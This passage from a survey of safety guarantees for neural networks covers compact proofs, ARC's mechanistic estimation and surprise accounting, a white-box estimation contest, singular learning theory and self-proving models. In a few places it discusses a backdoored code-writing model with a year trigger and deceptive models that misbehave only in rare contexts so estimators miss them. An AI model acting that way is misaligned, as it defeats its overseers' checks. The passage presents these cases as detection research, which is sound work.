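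Wu and colleagues found a more specific structure. In the usual case, a group of neurons relies on five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and every reordering simply swaps these vectors around. This gives an idealized network so symmetrical that a single run shows how it does on all 14,400 pairs of inputs. Their program then works in three steps:

1. It calculates the margin by which the idealized network prefers the right answer.
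2. For each pair of inputs, it finds an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones.
3. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

| Proof, averaged over 100 networks | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Vectors that swap places | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
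| Cosets | 0% | not given |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for the rest. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks didn't have the predicted structure. Some, for example, lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. Among the 55% of networks with no known departure from the predicted structure, the guarantee averaged 91.7%. All the networks fitted both older descriptions, so the failed proofs revealed structural differences that the earlier analyses had missed.

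The coset proof failed because the explanation leaves many weights undetermined, and the program has to assume the worst about them. Wu and colleagues do not treat this as a refutation. They had to turn an informal explanation into a program, and some of their worst-case assumptions may have been unnecessary. The failure would be stronger evidence against the coset account if its supporters had also tried and failed to write a good proof.

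A high bound is much harder to dismiss, because the program doesn't assume the explanation is true, and a false explanation can only lower the guarantee. Experiments that intervene on a network lack this protection. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network to which the coset account could not apply, and still got results in the same direction. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways to judge explanations, notes that compact proofs directly reward both accuracy and simplicity.

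### Larger models

Gross doesn't expect useful compact proofs for large language models as companies now deploy them. He thinks the bounds would become vacuous as soon as a proof did much more than run the model and merge nearly identical inputs. But he sees no fundamental obstacle if developers are willing to change a model to make proofs about it easier.

One project studies what a proof would need without completing one. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of all layers together. In principle, a proof could follow each crosscoder feature through the network instead of each input, but it would also have to bound how much features affect one another. In 2025, Gross expected the resulting bounds to be vacuous and hoped to use the sizes of these interactions to identify what the crosscoder fails to explain. He and Filan could not rule out that such a proof would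 take as much computation as brute force. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls the difficulty of writing proofs by hand the key bottleneck for larger models. Automated provers could help, but they can't find a short proof if none exists.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, changed the model instead. He removed the normalization steps from a model the size of GPT-2, which raised its loss by only 0.0087, and replaced some attention heads with short symbolic programs. He then proved that a circuit with three connections chooses the right closing quotation mark, single or double, on 1,280 prompts. Running the circuit on those prompts would show the same thing, but the proof also shows that the choice survives any small change to the circuit's final activations. The proof applies only to the rebuilt circuit, not the original model, and the circuit fails on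 a prompt that the solver found outside the set.

In Somani's smaller experiments, ordinary retraining restored the rebuilt network's performance by bypassing the new programs, so a proof about the programs would not have explained the network's behaviour. For the larger model, he froze all the other weights and trained only parts that have no effect when the programs are switched off.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works with pretrained transformers but makes a narrower claim. It starts from a mechanism observed on one input, such as a head that attends to a particular token, and proves that the mechanism holds throughout a limited neighbourhood of that input. For the code-writing model with a hidden trigger, a certificate around a 2023 prompt would be useful only if the neighbourhood included the same prompt with the year changed to 2024.

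For high-stakes uses, Gross suggests having a language model write an ordinary program for the task and then proving that the program is correct, rather than proving things about the model itself. This is usually much easier.

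## Estimating network behaviour without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which devised the backdoor game, also supported the work on compact proofs. But it doesn't expect provable guarantees to be practical for large networks, because of problems like structureless noise. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the general reason, which is that a lack of structure is hard to prove. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros because they know of no pattern that favours any digit, but this has long seemed too hard to prove.

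ARC therefore works with heuristic explanations, which give a best guess about a network's behaviour by treating its parts as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation between them. The guess may change when someone points out more structure. For the network that finds the largest of four numbers, ARC roughly followed the reasoning of the cubic proof but estimated the error terms instead of bounding them. The resulting estimate was much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved bounds were, but such estimates are not guaranteed to be right.

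### Surprise accounting

Gross and colleagues could judge a proof by its length and its bound. For heuristic explanations, ARC proposes surprise accounting, which measures both the cost and the benefit of an explanation in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who knows the explanation.

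ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, this is like 256 coin tosses that all come up heads, so the surprise is 256 bits. One partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which takes 1 bit to specify because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is 256 log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits. Adding the 1 bit for the explanation gives a total of about 107 bits.

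A better explanation is that the last gate combines two halves of the circuit, and one half is the negation of the other. Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR, and the NOT gates follow a matching pattern. Checking this takes 1 bit for the last gate, 15 for the NOT gates and 7 for the pairs of AND and OR gates. "P or not P" is always true, so there is no remaining surprise to add, and the total is 23 bits.

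ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. By this standard, a lookup table can adequately explain memorized facts if no explanation has a lower total surprise. ARC now mostly uses a simpler test, which compares the squared error of an estimate with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation.

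### Why structure helps with rare failures

Suppose developers have a detector C that outputs 1 if the output of a model M is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. They want to know the average of C(M(x)) over inputs x from a distribution D. If catastrophes are rare, random testing will probably find none.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simplified example of how structure could help. Suppose C outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the structure of M and D shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

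10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Estimating this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, whereas estimating the three probabilities separately takes roughly 3 million, or a million per condition. With that few, at least one condition would fail to appear about three-quarters of the time, but even a hundred times as many samples would be a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸.

This shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If they share a cause and always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. A model that plans a harmful action could easily create such a dependence, so the estimator needs an explanation that would include that dependence.

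### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that good enough explanations always exist. Let M be an architecture with weights θ that takes a context c and an input x, both random strings of bits. For every such architecture there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is an explanation π no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that for every error tolerance ε:

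- G takes at most on the order of 1/ε² times as long as one run of the network.
- G's squared error, averaged over contexts, satisfies

E_c[ (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x M_θ(c, x))² ] ≤ ε² · E_c[ Var_x M_θ(c, x) ].

- G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error from running the network on 1/ε² random inputs in each context. The context prevents π from simply containing the network's average output for G to copy.

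ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, explains that the usual rule is never to assume that behaviour on untested inputs resembles behaviour on tested ones, for the network or for any part of it. Suppose that π suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but for n-bit inputs a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because the tests don't justify changing the estimate for the remaining inputs. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, and π has to include it.

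The principle requires only that an estimator match sampling, because some networks contain randomness that has no shorter description. Suppose a network's output, 0 or 1, depends on ten input bits but otherwise follows no pattern. An estimator with time for 512 runs can check half of the 1,024 combinations and guess that half of the others give 1. Its estimate of the average output has an expected squared error of about 0.00012, compared with 0.00049 for 512 random samples. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on all networks will do much better than sampling on trained ones, which have more structure.

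This claim is worst-case over architectures and weights but average-case over contexts. ARC has not proved it in general. It has worked on special cases, and the most developed is a network with random weights.

### Cumulant propagation

Such an estimator has to track how the values inside a network depend on each other. Suppose that x₁, x₂ and x₃ are each independently true half the time, and consider the logic circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃). Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so treating the brackets as independent gives an estimate of 1/16. The correct answer is 1/8, because both brackets contain x₂.

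Cumulant propagation keeps track of such dependences through a network. Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and third-order ones describe skewness and three-way dependence. For a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero. The method goes through the network once, without running it on any input:

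1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. For independent standard Gaussian inputs, each variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
2. Multiply by the layer's weight matrix W. The means μ become Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. Higher cumulants follow similar exact rules.
3. Apply the ReLU. To do this, replace it with the polynomial that fits it best for a Gaussian with the estimated mean and variance, and calculate the new cumulants from that polynomial.
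4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, and return the estimated mean of the output.

Two neurons receive the same Gaussian input x and compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). A third neuron applies a ReLU to the first minus the second. That difference is x, so the third neuron's true mean is 0.399. If we track only the first two neurons' means, they cancel and the estimate is 0. If we also track their variances but treat the neurons as independent, the estimate is 0.33. If we include their covariance of −0.159, the estimate equals the true mean.

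If the third neuron adds the two instead, it computes |x|, whose mean is 0.798. Using only means and covariances gives an estimate of 0.824, because this treats |x| as a Gaussian that could be negative. Higher-order cumulants can correct the error, but they take a lot of compute. A layer of 256 neurons has about 65,000 second-order cumulants and 17 million third-order ones, counting duplicates. ARC's rule is roughly to keep cumulants of order d if nᵈ, where n is the layer's width, is less than the number of samples that could be run with the same compute.

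### Results for wide random networks

In May 2026, Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported that mechanistic estimation beats sampling for multilayer perceptrons with random Gaussian weights. For a network of width n and fixed depth, reaching an error of about ε takes on the order of n²/ε² operations with sampling and n/ε² with ARC's best algorithm, so the advantage grows with the width. Wide layers help because each neuron adds up many inputs, which makes the sum close to Gaussian.

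The theorem doesn't specify how wide a network has to be, so ARC ran experiments. For ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its best algorithms were more accurate than sampling with the same number of operations, across a range of seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they needed less than a hundredth as many operations to reach the same squared error. But they often took longer to run, because ARC had not optimized them for hardware.

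The advantage was even larger for rare events. Random testing with N samples is almost useless for estimating probabilities far below 1/N. With about the same number of operations, ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N with an error of less than 30%. If N is a million, such a probability is 10⁻⁸, and an event that rare would not occur at all in 99% of random tests of that size.

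ARC would eventually like to train networks on such estimates. A rare but disastrous event may never occur during ordinary training, but an estimator could account for it using the weights. In a small demonstration, ARC trained one network to imitate another by minimizing an estimated loss, which worked, but no better than ordinary training.

The guarantee is an average over random weights, which are the context c in the principle. It therefore implies little about trained networks, whose weights are extremely unusual among all possible settings. The method starts from a Gaussian approximation and tracks the lowest-order departures from it, but training can make particular higher-order departures important. An estimator for a trained network would need an explanation that identifies those departures.

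### Small trained networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of such test cases, in January 2026. It contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. A recurrent network reads the list one number at a time and updates its hidden neurons at each step.

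A network with ten parameters makes about one error in 13,000 on lists of two numbers. ARC used the weights to work out that the network's output is a linear function on each of six regions of the plane. In four regions the answer is always right, and in the other two a pair of coefficients matches to about one part in 2,048. This lets ARC calculate the error rate in a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs. The total surprise is about 40 bits, which ARC considers plausibly low enough for full understanding.

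A 32-parameter network that takes lists of three numbers is right 98.5% of the time. ARC roughly matched sampling by using approximate symmetries in the network's weights, and believes it more or less understands the network.

The same approach fails on a network with 432 parameters that handles lists of ten numbers. The number of linear regions grows exponentially with list length, so checking each one is impractical. ARC found that 5 of the network's 16 hidden neurons approximately compute running maxima, such as the largest number seen so far or the largest apart from one recent number. Most of the others have denser connections, and the approximation errors build up. ARC could not turn this partial understanding into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy, which is 95.3%.

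ARC says that matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough. Sampling is hard to match here because 10,000 random inputs are enough to measure the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. The random networks in the May experiments had about 330,000 parameters, so the difficulty comes from what training does to the weights rather than from their number.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

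Random networks also remain an unsolved problem, because cumulant propagation gets worse as networks get deeper. In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a competition to improve on it. Contestants submitted programs that receive a random network's weights and estimate its average outputs within a fixed compute limit. They could use any method, but ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* strongly predicted that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling.

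The score was the squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, with a minimum value set for that share. Lower scores are better. The two phases used different networks and budgets, so scores can be compared only within a phase.

| Phase and network | Entry or baseline | Public score |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: width 256, 32 layers | Plain sampling | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| | Team Puffi, based on cumulants | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ |
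| | skye_nygaard, fixed grid of inputs | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| | Team Puffi, fixed grid with corrections | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Phase 2: width 1,024, 16 layers | Plain sampling | about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| | 504aldo, based on cumulants | 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, the contestant skye_nygaard (2026) ran every network on the same fixed grid of evenly spread inputs, which scored 4.2 times better than random sampling. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* presents a mechanistic entry, which extended ARC's algorithm, from a team that also entered a grid. The mechanistic entry scored 18 times worse than the grid.

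*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), by another contestant, surveyed the published entries with help from a language model. Many of the strong entries used the network's structure, mainly to save computation, for example by skipping neurons that never fired in a short trial run. Team Puffi's grid entry also used a cumulant-style calculation to correct the sampled average, which reduced the error by 17.6%. Nobody had explained the top entry on the public leaderboard, which scored about five times better than Team Puffi's grid.

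The depth of the networks accounts for much of this. In tests by jamesrahenry, a basic analytic method and plain sampling did about equally well at the Phase 1 size when both used the same number of operations. With 12 layers, the analytic method did better at every width tested.

For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks wider and shallower to make methods like ARC's more competitive. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo describes an entry that ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard in September. It uses the network's structure, tracking the first three orders of cumulants and approximating the fourth, and it scored about 200 times better than plain sampling. Even a grid four times as efficient as random sampling would have scored more than 50 times worse than this entry.

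The method uses constants fitted to eight example networks. These constants also work for other random networks of the same shape because such networks resemble one another, unlike networks trained for different tasks.

Phase 2 closed on 17 October. In September the leading entries were more accurate than 504aldo's and used less compute, and 504aldo did not know how they worked. The prizes depend on a rerun with new networks, not on the public leaderboard. The winners will be announced on 15 November, according to a contestant's forum post, and AIcrowd has promised a report that classifies the submitted methods. The published Phase 2 evidence shows that a method based on structure can reach the top ten, but not whether the leaders used one.

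### Accuracy is not the same as being mechanistic

A fixed grid can have a lower average error than random sampling and still miss a hidden trigger, because the estimate is only reliable where behaviour between the grid points resembles behaviour at them. For example, a well-spread set of prompts set in 2023 would not reveal the trigger in the code-writing model described earlier. ARC's purpose therefore requires an estimate that is derived from the weights and also has a lower average error than sampling.

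ARC had hoped to find a formal test for this. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes a conjecture that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling. Sampling's squared error falls as 1/N, so its sum over all N is infinite, while the conjectured estimator's squared errors would have a finite sum. Researchers could then have asked AI systems to search for estimators with this property, without defining "mechanistic".

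After about six months of work, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to one formal version, which makes the general conjecture very likely false. ARC verified the counterexample in Lean. It shows that strict improvement isn't always possible, but it doesn't contradict the matching sampling principle, which requires only a match. Hilton and colleagues also note that evenly spread samples often achieve the same improvement over random ones without being mechanistic, so strict improvement isn't a reliable sign of a mechanistic method.

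### Failures that someone selects

Because the principle averages error over contexts, it allows rare, large errors. Suppose that a network's output lies between 0 and 1 and has an average variance of 0.01 within a context, and that the budget allows 10,000 samples. The principle then permits an average squared error of 10⁻⁶. If an estimator returns 0 when the true value is 1 in one context in ten million, this adds only 10⁻⁷ to the average. An attacker could search for that context, or a deceptive model could misbehave only there. Sampling within the context would reveal the failure immediately, so matching sampling's accuracy on average is a weaker requirement than matching it in every context.

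ARC accepts this limit. A context can itself be a program for the network to run, and π cannot describe that program because π must be written before anyone chooses the context. ARC considers accuracy in every context too much to ask, and makes its claim only for questions not selected adversarially.

ARC's "train and explain" version of the principle deals with a different kind of selection, which happens during training. It is the conjecture that for any training algorithm T that turns a random seed into weights, there is an explaining algorithm E that uses the same seed, takes at most a constant factor longer than T, and produces a good enough π. The accuracy requirement now averages over seeds as well as contexts. Because G comes before T in the statement, the conjecture has to hold even for training methods designed to make G fail.

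Suppose T tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. The final weights may contain no short explanation of that fact, but E can observe the search and record it in π. The same applies to a developer who retrains until a model passes an audit, provided E also observes the discarded runs. G has to trust what E reports. If G had to check π, ARC would allow it more time by a factor of the length of θ, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible in practice.

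This answers part of the objection. E can account for whatever selected the weights, but the statement doesn't cover someone who studies the finished network and then chooses a context. ARC's broader plan addresses that risk by also training the input distribution D to make catastrophes as likely as possible. If that search is part of T, E has access to it too. The protection would then depend on whether the developer's search finds the same weaknesses as the attacker's.

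Winer describes the intended sequence as monitoring training for new structure, turning that structure into advice for the estimator, estimating the probability of catastrophic failure, and training the model to reduce that estimate. In 2025 ARC was working on a first case involving a trained network, which had two layers and a very wide hidden layer, with only the second layer learning. ARC believed E could learn the necessary advice alongside training, but it still lacked an efficient way to compute the estimate from that advice unless the hidden layer was enormous.

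## Theories proposed in place of worst-case bounds

ARC's matching sampling principle covers every network but averages over contexts. Several other proposals also relax the worst-case requirement. Singular learning theory averages over the weights that fit the data. Scale-aware interpretability leaves out fine detail and aims to bound how much that detail could matter. A proposed theory of transfer would identify which findings about one model hold for others like it. Self-proving models keep a worst-case guarantee, but only for the program that checks a network's answers.

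### Singular learning theory

A uniform convergence bound has to allow for the worst network in a class. Singular learning theory (SLT), which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces that network with a Bayesian average. A Bayesian learner gives the weights w a probability proportional to φ(w)·exp(−nL(w)), where φ is a prior, n is the number of training examples and L is the average training loss. Adding this up over a region of possible weights shows how strongly the learner favours the region. The negative logarithm of the sum is the region's free energy. For large n it is approximately

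F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n,

where w* is the best setting of the weights in the region and λ is its learning coefficient. The learner favours regions with low free energy.

Near w*, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^λ as ε gets smaller, so a smaller coefficient λ means a larger volume of weights with nearly minimal loss. Take a single weight w with loss w². The loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. For ε = 0.0001, the intervals have lengths of 0.02 and 0.2. The formula for free energy follows because only weights within about 1/n of the minimum loss contribute much to the sum, and their volume is roughly n^(−λ).

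If the data determine all d weights, λ is d/2, but redundant weights lower it. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of the loss (u + v)², where raising u and lowering v by the same amount changes nothing, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), Hoogland argues that such redundancy helps explain why huge networks generalize. Classical theory predicts that excess error grows with the number of parameters, while in SLT it grows with λ, which can be much smaller.

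The theory also predicts sudden changes during learning. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.51 and a λ of 10, and another has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 50. Their free energies are equal at about 42,600 examples, so the learner stays in the first region until about that point, despite its higher loss, and then switches to the second.

### Measuring the learning coefficient

Nobody can directly measure a volume in a space with millions of dimensions. Researchers instead sample weights near the trained ones and see how much the loss rises. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the usual estimate:

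λ̂ = nβ · [ average L(w) over the samples − L(w*) ].

The sampling probability is proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), where β controls how strongly the samples favour low loss and γ keeps them near w*. With γ = 0, the formula gives exactly 1/2 for the loss w² and 1/4 for w⁴. For real networks, researchers generate samples by adding random noise to ordinary gradient steps.

Ji and colleagues report that changes in this estimate mark stages of learning in small transformers. Separate estimates for each attention head also distinguish the heads' roles in models whose mechanisms were already known. The coefficient should also measure compressibility, because specifying weights precisely enough to keep the loss within ε of its minimum takes about λ log(1/ε) nats. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* found that the estimates correlated closely with how far Pythia models could be compressed.

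Ji and colleagues ran the first test against a known circuit in a pretrained language model, Pythia-1B. The circuit predicts the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. They used interventions alone to identify it as 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks. They then measured how the loss changed around the weights of every component at 154 points in training.

The standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. Keeping the sampler closer to the original weights produced an estimate that reflected only the prior. Ji and colleagues therefore accepted only samples that preserved the predictions. Within that region the loss was almost perfectly quadratic. At one representative setting, terms beyond the quadratic contributed about 0.03% of the estimate, so there was hardly any sign of the flat, w⁴-like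 directions that distinguish singular learning theory (SLT) from older theory. The estimate also kept rising as the measurement became finer and never levelled off, so it gave no single value of λ.

The agreement with the circuit was mixed. At the end of training, the estimated coefficients ranked components in much the same order as the effects of switching them off (correlation 0.64), but the correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. During training, changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its causal effect. The correlation was nearly the same (0.50) when Ji and colleagues replaced the component's own effect with the median effect of all components, so curvature mostly followed a trend shared by the whole model. Curvature also did not reflect redundancy, since the summed curvature of the eight heads in the first layer correlated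 with the sum of their separate effects (0.71) but not with the effect of removing all eight together (0.03).

### Does the learning coefficient explain generalization?

Critics, including the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse, object that SLT doesn't explain why neural networks generalize. A bias toward solutions with a low λ helps only if those solutions suit the data, and the theory assumes the architecture's biases rather than explaining them.

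λ can depend on the architecture as well as the function learned, as a one-parameter example shows. Suppose a model has to learn a single number, and one architecture outputs w while another outputs w³. Both can represent every number. If the right answer is 0 and the loss is the squared error, λ is 1/2 for the first architecture and 1/6 for the second. If the right answer is 8, λ is 1/2 for both. So 0 counts as simpler than 8 in the second architecture, which helps only if 0 is often the right answer. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that λ stays the same under changes of coordinates that are smooth in both directions. This makes λ better defined than raw curvature, but λ still differs between these two architectures because the change from w to w³ isn't smooth in reverse at 0.

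Another objection is that the theorems describe Bayesian learners with large amounts of data, while developers train networks by gradient descent. Exact values of λ are also hard to obtain. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) mentions cases where an earlier formula is far from the known value.

Hoogland accepts that the Bayesian approximation leaves a gap, and proposes to test its predictions on normally trained networks. He also treats low λ as only an initial answer, since a deeper explanation would have to come from the algorithms that networks learn. He thus concedes much of Skalse's point, and his reply is similar to Sterkenburg and colleagues' argument about Occam's razor, that the missing premise concerns the data. SLT may still be useful for detecting changes during training, but for that purpose the results of Ji and colleagues matter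 more than the theorems.

For safety, Hoogland wants to distinguish models that behave identically in training but differ once deployed. SLT predicts which of two solutions with equal loss a Bayesian learner will favour, a principle that *Patterning* (2026) calls internal model selection. If their learning coefficients (λ) differ by 1, then after a million examples the learner favours the solution with the lower λ by roughly a million to one. But that solution could be the deceptive one. To use the prediction, a developer would need to know both coefficients and show that gradient descent is biased towards the same solution.

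### Ignoring detail safely

Proofs about large networks are difficult partly because many small, apparently random effects might add up. Physicists handle a similar problem with renormalisation. They average over the finest details of a system, adjust the remaining description so that it still predicts large-scale measurements, and repeat the process.

Imagine a long row of tiny magnets that each point up or down, where K is the strength with which neighbours tend to align. Averaging over every second magnet leaves a row of the same kind with a new strength K′, given by

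tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

If the strength K starts at 1, it falls to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and then 0.01 over four rounds, so distant magnets are almost independent. Physicists call a quantity irrelevant if it shrinks in this way and relevant if it grows. The calculation is exact for this row, so it shows how much influence the discarded magnets have at each stage.

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want similar tools for neural networks. They aim to find the natural scales at which a network organizes information, define which features matter at each scale, and establish when an explanation can safely leave out finer detail. For the last goal, they hope for "guarantees—or at least diagnostics". They don't claim that neural networks are renormalisable in the strict sense used in physics.

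The clearest parallel is with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. The noise level acts as a scale, because broad composition appears first and texture later. Language models have several candidate scales, including context length and the order of patterns by strength, and nobody knows which one is natural or how to combine them. Physicists also rely on locality, meaning that each part of a system interacts mainly with nearby parts, but it isn't clear what "nearby" means inside a network. Greenspan and colleagues warn that choosing the wrong scale or notion of distance could undermine the guarantees they want.

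They also point to sparse autoencoders, where a feature for "scientist" may split into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer as the dictionary grows, as if the autoencoder were resolving finer detail. But experiments by Peng and colleagues suggest that some of this splitting comes from the autoencoder's settings rather than the network's own scales. Greenspan and colleagues conjecture that networks contain a hierarchy of features, and cite gaps in certain spectra as evidence. Ji and colleagues found no such gap in Pythia-1B's curvature spectrum. Although that is a different spectrum, the result suggests that there won't always be an obvious cutoff between structure and noise.

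If the agenda succeeds, researchers could prove that whatever their explanation of a network leaves out cannot change the network's output by more than a known amount. This would address a central weakness of sparse autoencoders and circuits. However, the definition of "irrelevant" would have to suit safety, because a detail that hardly affects average behaviour may determine what a model does on one rare prompt.

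### When findings carry over to other models

Most mechanistic findings come from one trained network, but developers keep releasing new ones. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what justifies extending a finding to a model that nobody has examined. He suggests that two mechanisms can correspond in five ways: they may serve the same function, form at the same point in training, occupy similar positions, interact with other components in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of weight space. Researchers who claim to have found "the same circuit" should state which of these they mean. Joshi and colleagues similarly ask that the evidence match the causal claim.

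Trott tested two of these correspondences on a simple mechanism, attention heads that attend to the previous token. He examined four Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using nine random seeds for each model and 16 points in training. For each head, he averaged the share of each token's attention that went to the token before it in a set of stories.

The heads formed very consistently after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in all four model sizes. Larger models developed them slightly earlier, and their attention to the previous token rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that start near zero and rise to a plateau will be highly correlated, so these figures are less impressive than they seem. The heads' positions were less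 consistent than their timing. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

Someone who wants to find these heads in a new Pythia model therefore knows when to look but not exactly where. Trott studied only what the heads attend to, not whether they affect predictions. He chose an especially simple mechanism, and argues that if findings don't transfer in this easy case, they are unlikely to transfer in harder ones.

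The theory doesn't yet predict which pairs of models will share a mechanism. A statistical guarantee would also need a defined population of models, and Trott points out that released models are not a representative sample of possible ones. Even for random seeds, where the population is clear, finding a mechanism in all nine lets us conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 28% of seeds lack it. A developer who wants to reuse a safeguard on the next model would need much stronger evidence, or would have to test the safeguard again.

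One objection is that automated tools will soon analyse every new model from scratch, making transfer unnecessary. Trott replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how the mechanisms those tools find resemble one another. Automation seems likely to reduce the practical need for transfer, but only if researchers can trust the tools without comparing models.

### Self-proving models

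Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, divide the guarantee between a network and a separate checking program. The network receives an input x and gives an answer y. The program, called the verifier, then asks the network a series of questions and accepts or rejects the answer. A person writes the verifier for a particular task and proves two properties:

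- **Completeness:** for every input, some honest prover can always get the correct answer accepted.
- **Soundness:** for every input and every wrong answer, no prover can get the answer accepted with a probability above s.

Soundness holds even if the prover has access to the verifier's code and unlimited computing power, so it covers every network, regardless of training. The network itself has only an average-case property called verifiability, which is the probability that the verifier accepts its answer on an input drawn from a stated distribution. If this probability is β, the network answers correctly on at least a fraction β − s of those inputs.

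Their experiment used the greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest whole number that divides two others. The GCD of 84 and 30 is 6. As proof, the network supplies two whole numbers, such as −1 and 3, for which

(−1) · 84 + 3 · 30 = 6.

The verifier can check that 6 divides both 84 and 30 and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must divide the left-hand side, which equals 6, so none can be larger than 6. If the network answered 3, it could not produce a valid equation, because every integer combination of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6. Here s is zero, and the verifier sends the network no queries.

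Amit and colleagues trained transformers with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested each on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training method | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

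The reinforcement learning method rewarded the network whenever the verifier accepted its proof. It needed no example proofs but took millions of training steps, compared with 100,000 for the method with intermediate steps. That method showed the network some of the steps in the standard algorithm for finding the proof. The network did more than copy them, since it also proved answers that required more steps than its training examples showed.

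The table shows that giving the right answer is easier than proving it. For 2.6% of inputs, the best self-proving model gave a correct answer without a valid proof, so a user would have to reject those answers or try again. That share could be much higher on an unfamiliar distribution. Someone who deliberately chose difficult inputs could make the model less useful, but could not get the verifier to accept a wrong GCD.

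Amit and colleagues note that developers now widely use a related method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, to train large language models. This training alone doesn't provide the guarantee. The verifier has to be sound, which a handful of software tests is not, and someone has to run it on each answer after training.

### Tasks that depend on human judgment

Unlike a GCD, "harmless advice" has no exact definition. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models depend on hand-crafted verifiers. A network could learn to act as the verifier, but its soundness would be unproven. Human reviewers also make mistakes, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) examines that case.

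In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) treat human judgment as an oracle, a source of answers that the verifier can query but not inspect. They cite a proof that no efficient system can verify every computation that relies on such an oracle. If the result depends on all of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check each one. Earlier researchers avoided this problem by having two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, but this requires the models to be equally capable and one of them to be truthful.

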